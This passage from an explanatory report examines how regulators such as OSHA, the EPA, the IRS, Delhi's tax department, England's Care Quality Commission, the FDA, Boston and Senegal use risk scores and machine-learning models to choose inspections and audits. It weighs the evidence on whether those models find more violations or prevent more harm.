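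| Most past injuries | Several years of injury records | 1.9 times |
| Most predicted injuries | Injury records and a predictive model | 2.1 times |
| Largest estimated effect of an inspection | Injury records, a lottery and a causal forest | 2.2 times |

According to the published abstract of Johnson and colleagues' study, inspections could have averted up to twice as many injuries by targeting the workplaces where they were expected to avert the most, and nearly as many by targeting those with the most expected injuries. Either approach would have been worth up to $850 million over the decade.

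Most of the improvement comes from the simplest change, using a longer record so that a single bad year counts for less. Another likely reason is that the predictive model counts injuries, whereas OSHA's cutoff uses injuries per 100 workers. A shop with 60 workers and a rate of 12 has about 7 injuries a year, and a factory with 600 workers and a rate of 7 has 42. If an inspection prevents 9% of injuries at both, it prevents fewer than one a year at the shop and nearly four at the factory. A rule that counts injuries will therefore send more inspectors to large workplaces and fewer to small, dangerous ones.

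The same arithmetic helps explain why targeting expected injuries did almost as well as targeting averted injuries. If an inspection prevented the same percentage of injuries everywhere, the two rankings would be identical. Plants A and B switch places only because an inspection prevents 5% of injuries at A and 25% at B. That percentage surely varies among real workplaces too, but in OSHA's data it didn't vary enough, or predictably enough, to change the ranking much.

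Something similar happens with household electricity. *Using Machine Learning to Target Treatment* (Knittel and Stolper, 2025) applied causal forests to a randomized program that nudged households to save energy. Households saved an average of 9 kilowatt-hours a month, but predicted savings ranged from about 1 to 33. The two strongest predictors of a household's savings were how much electricity it already used and the value of the home.

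### What the near-tie means for other agencies

Few agencies choose firms for inspection at random and then track the firms they didn't choose. Without that data, an agency can't reliably estimate how much harm its inspections avert, but it may have years of records on harm itself. The OSHA result suggests that such an agency can rank firms by expected harm and get most of the benefit of ranking them by averted harm.

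Expected harm is also easier to predict. Among workplaces the lottery did not select, the researchers' model explained 68% of the variation in later injuries. They could not check the estimated effects the same way, because nobody can observe the effect at a single workplace. In another test, they trained the models only on the 2001–2006 lists, as OSHA would have had to do, and applied them to the 2007–2010 lists. Being picked for inspection prevented somewhat more injuries at the workplaces with the most predicted injuries than at those with the largest estimated effects. The difference was well within the margin of error, but there was no sign that the more complicated method, targeting by estimated effects, would have done better.

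A tie between the methods may partly reflect how hard it is to estimate effects. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) compares the same two approaches, targeting by risk and targeting by estimated effect, for choosing who gets help from a program. Targeting by risk generally beat random allocation. Targeting by effect did even better in simulations with accurate estimates, but such estimates were hard to get from limited data. So an agency that ran a larger lottery than OSHA's might find a bigger advantage in targeting by averted harm.

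The shortcut also depends on having a record of harm at every firm. An agency that learns about problems only through its own inspections has no such record, so a model of expected harm would miss the same problems as a model of violations. The tie is also a finding about injuries at American workplaces in the 2000s, and it might not hold for pollution if, say, the worst polluters were also the least likely to change after a visit.

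### How far the OSHA study reaches

OSHA never tried any of the alternative rules. The researchers calculated the gains from past data, and the size of the gains depends on the method. A 2017 version of the study by Johnson and colleagues used a different algorithm and estimated a gain of 66% instead of a rough doubling. The average effect of an inspection was 9% in both versions.

The rules also choose only from OSHA's existing lists, which held workplaces with injury rates several times the national average. The study therefore can't show what would happen if inspectors went to workplaces that OSHA had never listed, such as plants with clean records and serious hazards. The lottery left out listed workplaces with a recent comprehensive inspection, but the simulated gains cover the full lists. The researchers found that their injury predictions worked equally well outside the lottery group.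 That doesn't show whether a second visit soon after the first prevents as many injuries, which matters for a rule that might choose the same large factories year after year.

Employers report the outcome data themselves. An inspection could make an employer record injuries more carefully, which would hide some of the benefit, or encourage it to leave injuries out, which would create an apparent benefit. When the researchers dropped every workplace that OSHA had ever cited for bad record-keeping, the effect of being picked rose slightly, from 3.5% to 4%. This is some reassurance, though the check can't detect employers who underreport without being caught.

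The simulations also leave out deterrence, because they count only injuries at inspected workplaces. The researchers looked for a change in injuries at uninspected workplaces just above the cutoff, which faced a higher risk of a visit, and found none. But OSHA didn't tell employers they were on the list, so most had nothing to react to. Employers might respond differently to a published rule that always sent inspectors to the highest-ranked firms.

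Averted injuries are only one effect of an inspection. The 35-to-1 ratio of benefits to OSHA's costs excludes what employers spend on fixing hazards. Watson (2025), in *Heterogeneous Effects of Regulatory Enforcement*, compared plants that OSHA fined after surprise inspections with similar inspected plants that it didn't fine. Plants with fines above $100 per worker were 70% more likely to close, and their employment fell by about 1%. Plants with smaller fines had about 5% more employment than the unfined ones and half the chance of closing. Watson suggests that managers hadn't realized some safety fixes pay for themselves. Because Watson matched similar plants instead of using a lottery, hidden differences between them could account for part of the result. Among the lottery workplaces, being chosen for inspection had no significant average effect on sales, employment or survival, though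 gains at some could have offset losses at others.

### Two measures of success at the IRS

The IRS has faced a conflict between targets. When it piloted its selection model for individual returns, which it began developing around January 2020, both the tax assessed per hour and the no-change rate rose.

TIGTA's report doesn't give the size of either difference, but invented numbers show how a new rule can produce both more no-change audits and more money per hour. Suppose that each rule selects 100 returns and each audit takes 20 hours. Under the old rule, 30 audits end with no change and the other 70 bring in an average of $5,000, for a total of $350,000, or $175 an hour. Under the new rule, 45 audits end with no change and the other 55 bring in an average of $9,000, for a total of $495,000, or about $248 an hour. A model that selects returns with large gaps between reported and expected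 figures can produce this pattern, since some large gaps turn out to be legal.

Whether the new rule is better depends on how the IRS weighs money against trouble for taxpayers who owed nothing more, and that judgment can't come from a model. In this example, the IRS would gain $145,000 and audit 15 more of these taxpayers, or about $9,700 for each additional one. The choice was harder because the IRS commissioner had told Congress in February 2024 that AI already in use at the agency could reduce the number of no-change audits.

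Agencies have a practical reason to prefer the measure that counts violations, because an inspection that finds a violation is easy to defend. An audit that finds nothing looks like a mistake, even when the rule that selected it brings in more money overall. Conversable Economist argues that political pressure pushes regulators to pursue cases where they can prove wrongdoing.

The IRS's official aim is not either measure but to select returns that promote "the highest degree of voluntary compliance", and TIGTA cites research that audits lead other taxpayers to pay more of what they owe. Tax assessed per hour leaves out this effect and any change in what audited taxpayers report in later years. The IRS used random sampling and control groups in the pilot, so it could compare the two groups' later returns and at least estimate how audits change the behavior of the people audited.

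## Whether model-chosen inspections find more violations

The gains at OSHA come from a simulation, but the EPA, the IRS and Delhi's tax department have each sent inspectors to firms that a model chose. At the EPA, the share of inspections that found violations nearly doubled. Delhi's model was accurate, but the inspections changed little. More than half of the IRS audits were still open at the end of 2025. England's hospital regulator inspected hospitals regardless of their scores, so researchers could compare the scores with what inspectors found. The scores did not distinguish good hospitals from poor ones.

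### The EPA field test

The EPA's hazardous-waste model began as a summer project at DSSG, a fellowship program for data scientists. About 30% of the EPA's inspections found a violation, and 26% of those violations led to a formal enforcement action, a rough sign of a more serious breach. But formal action came a year and a half after the inspection on average, and could take as long as 27 years. Using it as the model's label would have marked many serious recent cases as clean, so the fellows settled for any violation. The University of Chicago lab that continued the work later switched to severe violations.

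The lab's model beat the EPA's historical hit rate on past records, but regulators still doubted it. The lab therefore proposed a "horse race" between the model and the EPA's program staff, as it recounts in University of Chicago Energy & Environment Lab's *Increasing Inspection Efficiency using Machine Learning*. The test had four steps:

1. The EPA took all the large quantity generators that were eligible for inspection in a given year. These sites produce at least 1,000 kilograms of hazardous waste a month, or more than one kilogram of the most dangerous kinds. They include factories, laboratories and hospitals.
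2. EPA staff and the model each chose their top sites from this pool. According to Meckel (2019), in *Are Inspections Going to Waste?*, a talk by one of the researchers, each side chose half of the sites.
3. Inspectors visited both sets of sites.
4. The researchers compared the two hit rates, counting only severe violations.

Greenstone presented preliminary results in October 2018. Inspectors had found severe violations at 22% of the sites staff chose and 40% of the sites the model chose.

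Greenstone also worked out what this gap would mean for the whole program. The EPA made about 1,190 hazardous-waste inspections in fiscal year 2017. At a hit rate of 22% they would find 262 severe violators, and at 40% they would find 476, or 214 more. Alternatively, the EPA could find 262 violators with 655 inspections (262 ÷ 0.40), 535 fewer than it made.

These figures assume that the model's hit rate would stay at 40%, but it might fall. In the test the model chose only half of the sites, from the top of its list, and to choose all of them it would have to go further down. If its first 500 choices had a hit rate of 40% and its next 500 a rate of 30%, the overall rate would be 35%. The staff's 22% also came from their first choices, so the gap could remain even if both rates fell. Another limitation is that the 1,190 were hazardous-waste inspections of all kinds, while the test covered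 only large quantity generators.

Greenstone didn't report the number of inspections in the test or a margin of error. A gap of 18 percentage points would have a margin of error of about ±13 points with 100 inspections in each group, and about ±6 with 400. Greenstone also didn't report whether inspectors knew how each site was chosen. Inspectors who knew might have searched the model's sites more or less thoroughly than the others.

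### Why the published gains differ

The lab puts the gain at 82%, which is the rise from 22% to 40%. Greenstone put it at 80%, and the abstract of the research paper, *Can Machine Learning Improve the Environment?*, gives 79%. Rounding alone could explain the differences, because rates of 39.6% and 22.1% would round to 40% and 22% but yield a gain of 79%. The test was also still running when Greenstone spoke, so later inspections may have changed the rates slightly.

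The back-test gains were smaller. Greenstone and Meckel both reported 50%. ACT-IAC's *Enforcement Targeting* (2022), a short profile of the project, gives 47%, and the paper's abstract gives 46%. The back-test covered only sites that the EPA had already inspected, about 2% of the total, so it couldn't count violations the model might have found at sites inspectors had never visited. In the field, the model could pick any eligible site, which may be why it did better there.

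The researchers could not have known this in advance, because the error could have gone the other way. Inspectors sometimes choose a site for a reason that isn't in the database, such as a leaking drum visible from the road. A model trained on those visits would overrate sites with similar records but no leaking drum. If this had been a large problem at the EPA, the model's hit rate would have dropped in the field.

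### What the EPA test did not measure

The published results are counts of severe violations and don't measure pollution. DSSG had projected that its early version of the model would reduce pollution by 960,000 tons a year, compared with 340,000 tons under the EPA's existing practice. The fellows assumed that each formal enforcement action reduces pollution by 3,000 tons, the average for past actions. On that assumption, 960,000 tons requires 320 formal actions a year, and therefore about 1,230 violations. The EPA was making about 1,500 inspections a year, so the model would have had to find violations at four out of five of them, up from three in ten. The extra violators would also have had to pollute as much on average as the ones the EPA already caught, and a few very large sites can raise that average.

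Inspectors also have to get violations fixed. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Trends in Resource Conservation and Recovery Act State-Level Enforcement Data* (2026) covers 6,827 large quantity generators outside California. From 2020 through 2024, federal and state inspectors visited these sites 8,800 times and found at least one violation on 4,661 visits, or 53%. This rate is far above the EPA staff's 22%, partly because it includes minor violations. The agencies took 5,156 enforcement actions, but only 861 were formal and only 535 carried a penalty. Informal actions, such as letters and phone calls, may be enough for minor violations like a missing label on a drum.

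The EPA's inspection schedule also limits how much a model can change at these sites. The agency expects inspectors to visit 20% of large quantity generators each year, so that every site is visited within five years, and from 2020 through 2024 they visited 81% of them. Where inspectors keep to this schedule, a model mostly decides which sites they visit first and which they revisit, much as Chicago's restaurant model only reorders routine inspections. Earlier visits still matter, because finding a leak three years sooner can prevent three years of leaking. A model has more influence in the 15 states that had the EPA's approval for a different plan, often to free up inspectors for smaller sites. Those states inspected 65% of their large quantity generators on average.

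### The national rollout

The EPA decided to use the model nationwide, and according to the University of Chicago Energy & Environment Lab it now does so "to inform site selection". EPA (2025), the agency's AI strategy, still listed enforcement targeting as a "proof-of-concept model", but it cited an inventory that staff had accessed in August 2024. The EPA's February 2026 inventory lists the model as deployed. The model is the only deployed AI system in that inventory that the agency classes as high-impact, according to National Law Review's *An Assessment of EPA's Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2026).

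The rollout's effect depends mostly on the states. The EPA led only 8% of the 8,800 inspections that its inspector general studied, or about 140 a year, in a period when the pandemic reduced inspections. An 18-point gap on 140 inspections would mean finding about 25 additional severe violators a year. If the states also used the model, and it beat their staff by as much as it beat the EPA's, the gain across all 1,760 yearly inspections would be more than 300. The field test compared the model only with the EPA's choices, so it can't show whether the model would beat state staff by as much. The gain also depends on whether inspectors follow the model's suggestions. J-PAL's *The Robot Made Me Do It* describes a trial under the Clean Air Act in which the researchers plan to study this.

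### The largest partnerships at the IRS

The first results from the IRS look much worse. For tax year 2021, the Large Partnership Compliance model analyzed 282,884 returns and flagged 1,617. The IRS reviewed 150 of those and put 82 returns on its examination list. By December 31, 2025, it had closed 36 of the 82 cases, 33 of them with no change to the return. TIGTA redacted the details of the other three but lists them under "closed with an adjustment" and "closed without examination", so at most three of the 36 had produced an adjustment.

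A no-change rate of 92% probably overstates the failure, because audits that find nothing tend to finish first. An examiner who finds a problem has to calculate the adjustment, argue it with the partnership's lawyers and perhaps defend it on appeal before closing the case.

The distortion can be large. Suppose the IRS audits 100 partnerships, and 60 of the audits will end with no change and 40 with an adjustment. After two years, all 60 no-change audits have closed, but only five of the others have. The no-change rate so far is 60 out of 65, or 92%, although the final rate will be 60%.

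Among the real audits, 46 returns were still undecided. The IRS was examining 43 and had not yet assigned the other three to an examiner. The final no-change rate will be 40% if all 46 end with an adjustment and 96% if none do.

The 82 partnerships are among the largest in the country, so earlier audits of similar partnerships are a better comparison than the 47% no-change rate for partnerships of all sizes in tax year 2021. For tax years 2010 to 2018, GAO found that an average of more than 80% of audits of partnerships with over $100 million in assets and at least 100 partners ended with no change, according to Accounting Today's *IRS plans better audits of large partnerships*. That was twice the rate for large corporations. For the 82 to match a rate of 80%, 33 of the 46 undecided returns would also have to end with no change. The model may therefore still turn out to be better than earlier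 methods, or no better.

Even the final figure won't show whether model-chosen audits find more violations. The IRS tested and refined its selection process in an earlier project, but TIGTA reports no comparison of the model's choices with returns that staff chose from the same year. A no-change result may also mean that the return was correct or that the examiner could not find what was wrong with it. Some large partnerships have many layers and hundreds of thousands of partners. The IRS unit that examines partnerships had 1,079 employees in January 2025 and lost more than 20% of them by the end of the year, while these audits were under way.

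It is also unclear how much money is at stake when an audit succeeds. A study cited by TIGTA found that the average adjustment in audits of complex partnerships was eight times the average for large corporations. GAO found that when an audit changed a large partnership's return, the average adjustment was minus $264,000, so on balance the changes favored the partnerships. The two studies may not cover the same partnerships.

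### Delhi's bogus firms

A field test can also show whether anything changes after inspectors find a violation. In *Is Model Accuracy Enough?* (2024), Barwahwala, Mahajan and colleagues tested this for a kind of tax fraud that uses firms existing only on paper.

Under a value-added tax, a shop owes tax on what it sells but can subtract the tax it paid on what it bought. A bogus firm gives the shop an invoice for goods that never existed, and the shop subtracts tax that nobody paid. *Catching Value Added Tax evaders in Delhi using Machine Learning* (Mahajan, Mittal and Reich, 2019) cites media reports that put the loss in Delhi at about $300 million a year. The tax department has few inspectors. When they find a bogus firm, the department can cancel its registration.

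The researchers trained a model on several years of tax returns. *Who's bogus?* (2018), an earlier paper on the project, points out that the labels were certain only for the firms the department had caught, because any of the others might have been bogus too.

Inspectors then visited the firms that the model had flagged, except for a random group that the researchers held back. The model was accurate in the field as well as on past data, and many of the flagged firms did not exist. But the inspections did not significantly increase cancelled registrations or recovered tax compared with the firms held back.

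An invented example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose the model flags 200 firms, and inspectors visit 100 of them and find that 70 don't exist, a hit rate of 70%. A year later, the department has cancelled the registrations of 60 of the firms it visited and 55 of those it didn't. The inspections therefore led to only five more cancellations, because the department would have caught most of these firms anyway.

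Barwahwala and colleagues give two reasons for their result. The first is selection bias, since a model trained on firms the department has caught can become good at finding the kind of firm the department would catch anyway. The second is that the model fitted poorly into the department's existing systems. When an inspector reports that a firm doesn't exist, the department recovers no money until somebody acts on the report.

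### A hospital score that failed

The Care Quality Commission regulates health and social care in England. In 2013 it introduced a risk score called Intelligent Monitoring for NHS trusts, which run the country's public hospitals. The score combined about 150 indicators, such as death rates, waiting times, whistleblower reports and the share of staff vaccinated against flu. Each indicator counted as 0 for no evidence of risk, 1 for risk or 2 for elevated risk, and the score was the total as a percentage of the highest possible total. For example, a trust with 150 indicators, eight at risk and five at elevated risk, had 18 points out of 300, or 6%, which put it in the second-highest of six risk bands. All indicators counted equally, so a low vaccination rate could add as many points as a high death rate.

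The commission had promised to inspect every trust by July 2016 whatever its score, so low-scoring trusts had inspection results as well as high-scoring ones. *Intelligent Monitoring?* (Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues, 2016) compared the rating from each of the first 103 inspections, which covered 90 trusts, with the trust's latest score before the visit. On average, the score came 77 days before the visit.

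| Score before the inspection | Rated "Outstanding" or "Good" | Rated "Requires improvement" or "Inadequate" | Share with a poor rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher risk (bands 1–3) | 11 | 39 | 78% |
| Lower risk (bands 4–6) | 10 | 43 | 81% |

If the commission had inspected only the trusts scored as higher risk, its hit rate would have been 78%, about twice that of the EPA's model. But it would have found slightly more poor care per visit at the trusts scored as lower risk. Most trusts got a poor rating, so almost any way of choosing them would have produced a high hit rate.

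The score did somewhat better at finding the worst trusts. The highest-risk band contained 27 of the 103 inspections, and six of them (22%) ended in an "Inadequate" rating, compared with seven of the other 76 (9%). With so few cases, the difference could be due to chance, and a regulator that visited only the highest-risk band would have missed seven of the 13 "Inadequate" ratings. Griffiths and colleagues concluded that the commission could not use the score to set priorities.

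The ratings are inspectors' judgments, so a score might differ from them because the inspectors were wrong. But the commission wanted the score to predict where its inspectors would find problems, and the score didn't.

The commission had been more optimistic early on. After 18 inspections, its chief inspector of hospitals said that trusts in the highest-risk band tended to give poorer care and called the tool "a good indicator of where problems are likely to be", according to Digital Health's *CQC updates trust risk ratings*. The commission later replaced Intelligent Monitoring with a new system, according to *Using big data to detect failing hospitals*, a summary by Britain's public research funder, UKRI.

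### When a higher hit rate means less harm

| Case | Recorded outcome | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPA hazardous waste | Severe violation found | Model's choices against staff's choices | 40% against 22% |
| IRS large partnerships | Adjustment to the return | None | 33 of 36 closed cases had no change; 46 returns undecided |
| Delhi bogus firms | Firm does not exist | Flagged firms inspected against flagged firms held back | Accurate model, no significant rise in cancellations or recovered tax |
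| English hospitals | Inspectors' rating of the trust | High scores against low scores | No reliable difference in ratings |

The two models that learned from past inspection results, at the EPA and in Delhi, predicted well in the field. The English score did not use past inspection results, and the IRS model mostly searches for unusual returns. Four cases are too few to show that training on past results explains the better predictions, and the tasks also differ in difficulty. An inspector can check in an afternoon whether a firm exists at its registered address, while an audit of a partnership with $10 billion in assets takes years and its result depends partly on the examiner's skill.

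Only the EPA tested its model against its own staff on the same pool of sites. That test shows which of the two finds more severe violations, but not whether the inspections reduced harm. The Delhi study measured what the inspections achieved, without comparing the model's choices with the tax department's.

One experiment could answer both questions. EPA staff and the model would each list 400 sites, and inspectors would visit a random half of each list. Researchers would compare hit rates between the two lists, and later spills between the visited and unvisited halves of each. Johnson and colleagues used OSHA's lottery to make the second comparison for injuries. Spills are harder to study because they are rarer. If 2% of sites had a spill in a given year and inspections prevented a quarter of them, 200 unvisited sites would have about four spills and 200 visited sites about three. The EPA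 would need many thousands of sites, or many years, to distinguish that difference from chance.

Without such a test, an agency has to judge how closely its label corresponds to harm. The EPA's enforcement policy applies the term "significant noncomplier" to companies that have exposed people to hazardous waste, but also to chronic violators and to companies that depart substantially from the terms of a permit. A model's hit rate could therefore rise a great deal with little effect on anyone's health if the model mostly found more permit violations. The same rise could prevent a lot of harm if the model found more sites where waste was escaping and the agency then made the companies stop the leaks.

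## Who ends up being inspected

A risk score ranks firms, but which ones are inspected also depends on how many inspections the agency can carry out, how it divides them among regions, what it counts as a violation and how much freedom it gives its staff.

Suppose an agency has two regional offices, North and South, and can make four inspections. It has scored eight firms by the chance that an inspection would find a severe violation. The northern firms score 0.60, 0.50, 0.45 and 0.40, and the southern firms score 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. Adding up the scores of the firms it inspects gives the number of severe violations it can expect to find.

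| How the agency uses the scores | Scores of the firms visited | Expected severe violations |
|---|---|---|
| Highest scores in the country | 0.60, 0.50, 0.45, 0.40 | 1.95 |
| Two visits for each region | 0.60, 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 1.60 |
| Three highest scores, plus a lottery among the other five firms | 0.60, 0.50, 0.45 and one at random | 1.76 |
| Highest scores, but staff swap the firm at 0.50 for the firm at 0.10 | 0.60, 0.45, 0.40, 0.10 | 1.55 |

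Inspecting firms by national ranking finds the most violations but leaves the southern office idle. Giving each region two visits finds 18% fewer. The figure for the staff's swap assumes that the score includes everything anyone knows about the firms. If staff had heard that the firm scored at 0.10 had just dismissed its maintenance crew, the true chance of a violation there could be well above 0.50, and the swap would be an improvement.

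### How state limits shrink the gain

Under the Clean Water Act, the EPA and the states regulate more than 300,000 facilities and inspect fewer than 10% of them each year, according to Stanford University's *Stanford students deploy machine learning to aid environmental monitoring*. The article describes a 2018 study by three graduate students, Miyuki Hino, Elinor Benami and Nina Brooks. They trained models on past inspections to predict a facility's chance of failing an inspection from its location, industry and inspection history. They then scored every facility, including those never inspected, and simulated four ways of reassigning inspections.

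In the least constrained scenario, the simulated inspections found more than seven times as many violations as the existing ones. If the number of inspections stays the same, a gain that large is possible only when fewer than one in seven existing inspections finds a violation, because at best every inspection finds one.

The gain fell to about double when the students added realistic constraints, giving every facility a minimum chance of a visit and accounting for each state's inspection budget. State inspectors can't work in other states, so if the riskiest facilities cluster in a state with few inspectors, most of those facilities go unvisited. The minimum chance also sends some inspectors to facilities with low scores.

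Both figures are predictions, and many of the extra predicted violations are at facilities without a recent inspection, where nobody knows whether the model is right. The smaller figure is close to the result of the EPA's hazardous-waste field test, in which the model's hit rate was nearly double the staff's. That test used a different model under a different law, so it only mildly supports the figure.

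### Which facilities and which violations count

The three students warned that scoring could steer inspectors away from low-income or minority areas. Benami later examined this risk with Whitaker and other colleagues in *The Distributive Effects of Risk Prediction in Environmental Compliance* (2021), which studied an EPA initiative that aimed to halve the rate of "significant noncompliance" with the Clean Water Act by 2022. A facility gets this label if it badly or repeatedly exceeds its permit limits, or if it fails to submit required reports on its discharges. Two apparently technical choices affected which communities would get the most attention.

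The initiative covered facilities with individual permits, which each apply to a single site, but left out those with general permits, which apply to many sites that do similar work. States did not yet have to send the EPA reports from facilities with general permits. But the kind of permit a facility holds depends largely on its state. About 42% of the country's sewage treatment plants had general permits, and the mix differed even between neighboring states such as Virginia and North Carolina. The discharge limits in the two kinds of permit overlapped heavily.

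| Fiscal year 2018 | General permits (left out) | Individual permits, major facilities | Individual permits, minor facilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilities | 37,804 | 3,619 | 24,682 |
| Share in significant noncompliance | 29.5% | 31.7% | 29.8% |
| Average minority share of the local population | 24% | 30% | 17% |
| Average local population per square mile | 1,173 | 1,298 | 663 |

Across the two groups of individual permits, the average minority share of the surrounding population is about 19%, compared with 24% around the facilities left out. The initiative therefore focused on areas with lower minority shares, although the two kinds of facility broke the rules about equally often. The EPA was following the timetable of its reporting rule, and could produce this result without considering demographics.

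The table also combines different kinds of violations. Of the 11,155 general-permit facilities in significant noncompliance, 10,110 had failed to send in reports, and only 953 were labeled for excess discharges. An agency that targeted the whole category would send many inspectors to ask about missing reports, but targeting only recorded excess discharges would skip the facilities that didn't report, some of which may be polluting.

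The EPA also chose to measure success by the share of facilities in noncompliance, regardless of how far each one exceeded its limits. To see what difference this made, Benami and colleagues built two random forests from the same 27 variables. One used classification to predict whether a facility would be in significant noncompliance because of its discharges. The other used regression to predict how far the facility would exceed its limits.

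To add up different pollutants, they divided each percentage over the limit by the percentage the EPA treats as serious, which is 40% for ordinary pollutants such as nitrogen and 20% for toxic ones. A hypothetical plant that twice discharges 50% more nitrogen than its permit allows has an overage of 50/40 + 50/40 = 2.5. Another that twice discharges 800% more has an overage of 40. Bringing either plant back within its limits would lower the noncompliance rate by the same amount. If the plant with the smaller overage breaks its limit in every quarter, the classification model gives it a probability of violation close to 1 and may rank it above the other plant.

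Real discharges are about this uneven. Among individual-permit facilities with the label and nitrogen records, the half with the smallest overages accounted for 1.8% of the total overage, while a single facility accounted for 40%.

Benami and colleagues then picked the same number of facilities from the top of each model's ranking. About half the facilities were on both lists.

| Facilities near the top of the ranking | Classification | Regression |
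|---|---|---|
| Share that turned out to be in significant noncompliance | 97% | 87% |
| Average overage | 116 | 210 |
| Average minority share of the local population | 16.7% | 19% |
| Average local population per square mile | About 400 | Nearly 700 |

The classification list has a better hit rate, but the regression list covers much more of the excess pollution. The regression list also directs more inspections to cities and to areas with more minority residents, though the difference in minority share is only about two percentage points. Local incomes are about the same for both lists.

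Errors in the models could have caused these differences, so the researchers repeated the comparison using the facilities' actual discharges instead of predictions. The two lists still differed. Of the facilities with the largest overages, 18.7% were in areas that the EPA's screening tool flags as environmentally vulnerable, compared with 13.5% of those picked by noncompliance status. The choice of what to predict therefore affects which facilities get attention, even with perfect predictions.

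Neither list ranks facilities by harm. Exceeding a limit of 100 units by half counts the same as exceeding a limit of 1,000 units by half, and the damage also depends on the river. The simulation covered only facilities that had reported their discharges, so it can't show where inspectors would go if non-reporting facilities were included.

### One-day visits for low scorers

An agency can also use a low score to shorten a visit instead of skipping it. In April 2026 the FDA began a pilot of one-day "inspectional assessments". According to its announcement, the agency selects sites based on product type, past inspection results and features of the site's operations (FDA, 2026). The pilot covers food plants, makers of medical products and clinical research sites, but excludes the higher-risk and more complex ones. Investigators can stay longer if they find something serious.

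Richardson and Snow (2026) report in *One Day at a Time*, a post on a blog about FDA law, that Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said AI had identified the low-risk sites. When they wrote in May, the FDA had not published which AI tools it used, what data went into them or what cutoff it used for low risk. It had updated Elsa, its in-house language model, on the day of the announcement, but had not said whether the pilot used it. The FDA had also not released a protocol for a one-day visit. A full inspection of a drug plant must cover at least four of six systems, such as production and laboratory controls, and an abbreviated inspection must cover at least two.

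By late April the FDA had completed about 46 assessments. Most ended in "no action indicated", the grade for a site that investigators found in compliance. Investigators extended some of the others beyond a day. The FDA planned to continue the pilot until the fiscal year ended on September 30.

The FDA would expect this result if its low-risk label were accurate, but also if one day were too short to find the problems. Suppose investigators make 200 one-day visits and record no action at 188 of them, or 94%. The other 12 could be all the sites with a serious problem, or they could be 30% of 40 such sites. In the second case, 28 sites with serious problems get a clean grade.

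The no-action rate also needs to be compared with the rate for all sites. If 94% of all FDA-regulated sites would get a clean grade, a 94% rate among the low-risk ones would mean that the label had no predictive value. England's hospital score failed this kind of comparison. And 46 visits across several programs are too few to reveal much. If 5% of the sites had a serious problem and investigators never missed one, they would still find none in 46 visits about one time in eleven.

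The FDA could distinguish between these explanations by fully inspecting a random sample of the sites it rates as low-risk and a random sample of the rest. It planned instead to evaluate the pilot by how long visits last, how often investigators extend them and how useful the findings are for later targeting. The extension rate would miss a problem that takes three days to find, because investigators extend a visit only after seeing something on the first day.

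### Restaurant inspectors in Boston

Investigators in the FDA's pilot decide how long to stay. Many agencies also let inspectors decide where to go, so a good list can go largely unused. In *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms*, Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues (2019) studied this problem with Boston's Inspectional Services Department, which checks restaurants for health violations. Inspectors were supposed to visit every restaurant in their area twice a year but reached only 40%, so the order of their visits mattered.

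In February and March 2016 the city ranked restaurants in three ways. Inspectors ranked the ones they intended to visit. A simple formula ranked restaurants by their average number of past violations. A random forest used past violations and data from the review site Yelp, such as ratings, prices and opening hours. The city combined the top restaurants from all three rankings into one list for each inspector, shuffled the order and asked the inspectors to work down it. It told them that the data team had added restaurants likely to have violations, but did not mention algorithms.

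The department gives each violation one, two or five points, depending on its severity. In *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms*, Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues (2022) found an average of 6.8 points at restaurants that only the inspectors ranked highly, and about five points more at restaurants that an algorithm ranked highly. The simple average did almost exactly as well as the random forest, but the sample was too small to rule out a sizable difference.

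But the inspectors visited only 361 of the 1,042 restaurants on their lists, and they were half as likely to visit one that an algorithm had recommended as one that they had ranked highly themselves. This reduces the gain from using an algorithm. Suppose an inspector's list has 20 of the inspector's own choices, averaging 6.8 points, and 20 of an algorithm's, averaging 11.8. If the inspector visits ten from the first group and five from the second, the average is 8.5 points a visit, only a third of the way from 6.8 to 11.8.

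The researchers looked for good reasons why inspectors skipped restaurants. They found little evidence that the inspectors' choices shortened their trips, reached more overdue restaurants, or concentrated on the most serious violations or the most popular places. The published version, *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024), concludes that inspectors overrode the lists partly to serve other goals, but did not achieve better outcomes. Friendships with owners are an unlikely explanation, because the department moved inspectors to a new area every two years. The researchers found some signs that inspectors rejected a recommendation when the restaurant didn't match their own idea of what a bad one looks like.

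The five-point gap comes only from restaurants that inspectors visited. If they skipped restaurants on the algorithms' lists that they knew to be clean, the ones they did visit would look worse than the full lists, and the gap would be too large. The researchers tested for this and found that it was unlikely to explain the whole gap. Another difficulty is that a restaurant may have a long record of violations because a strict inspector used to cover its area.

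Boston's arrangement is typical. The 2022 version includes interviews with 29 inspection departments in other large cities. All gave inspectors considerable freedom to set their own priorities, and those that had tried complex models had gone back to simpler methods.

### Tax inspectors in Senegal

In Senegal, tax inspectors' choices of firms to audit turned out better than those made with a score. Until 2018, inspectors picked every firm they audited. The tax administration then used the score to pick about half of the audits in participating offices (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2022, *How to Target Enforcement at Scale*).

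The score combined ten warning signs. Four were discrepancies, such as a firm declaring lower sales than customs records or government contracts implied. Six were anomalies, such as a profit margin far below those of similar firms. The researchers set the weights by judgment and gave discrepancies more weight, because a low margin can also come from a bad year or poor management. They chose a simple formula over machine learning because inspectors could understand it and few past audit results were digitized. An early random forest had predicted past evasion about as well as the formula.

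*Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) reports that inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to carry out the audits that the score had selected. Those audits detected 47% less evasion than the ones inspectors had selected, were less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption. Another 2025 version of the paper also finds that they detected less evasion, but puts the gap at 89%. The 47% figure is the better one to use because *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats* (Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues, 2026) repeats it, and World Bank analysts have rerun the code behind that version.

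The preliminary results from 2022 help explain the gap. The firms inspectors chose had declared sales 53% larger on average than the firms selected using the score, because low declared sales counted as a warning sign in the score. Evasion as a share of sales was about the same in both groups. If two firms with sales of $1 million and $1.53 million each hide 10% of their sales, an audit of the larger one uncovers 53% more evasion.

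Only about 28% of taxpayers appeared in customs, procurement or similar records from third parties. Among those firms, inspections were more likely to find evasion when the score chose the firm than when inspectors did. Among the others, they were less likely to.

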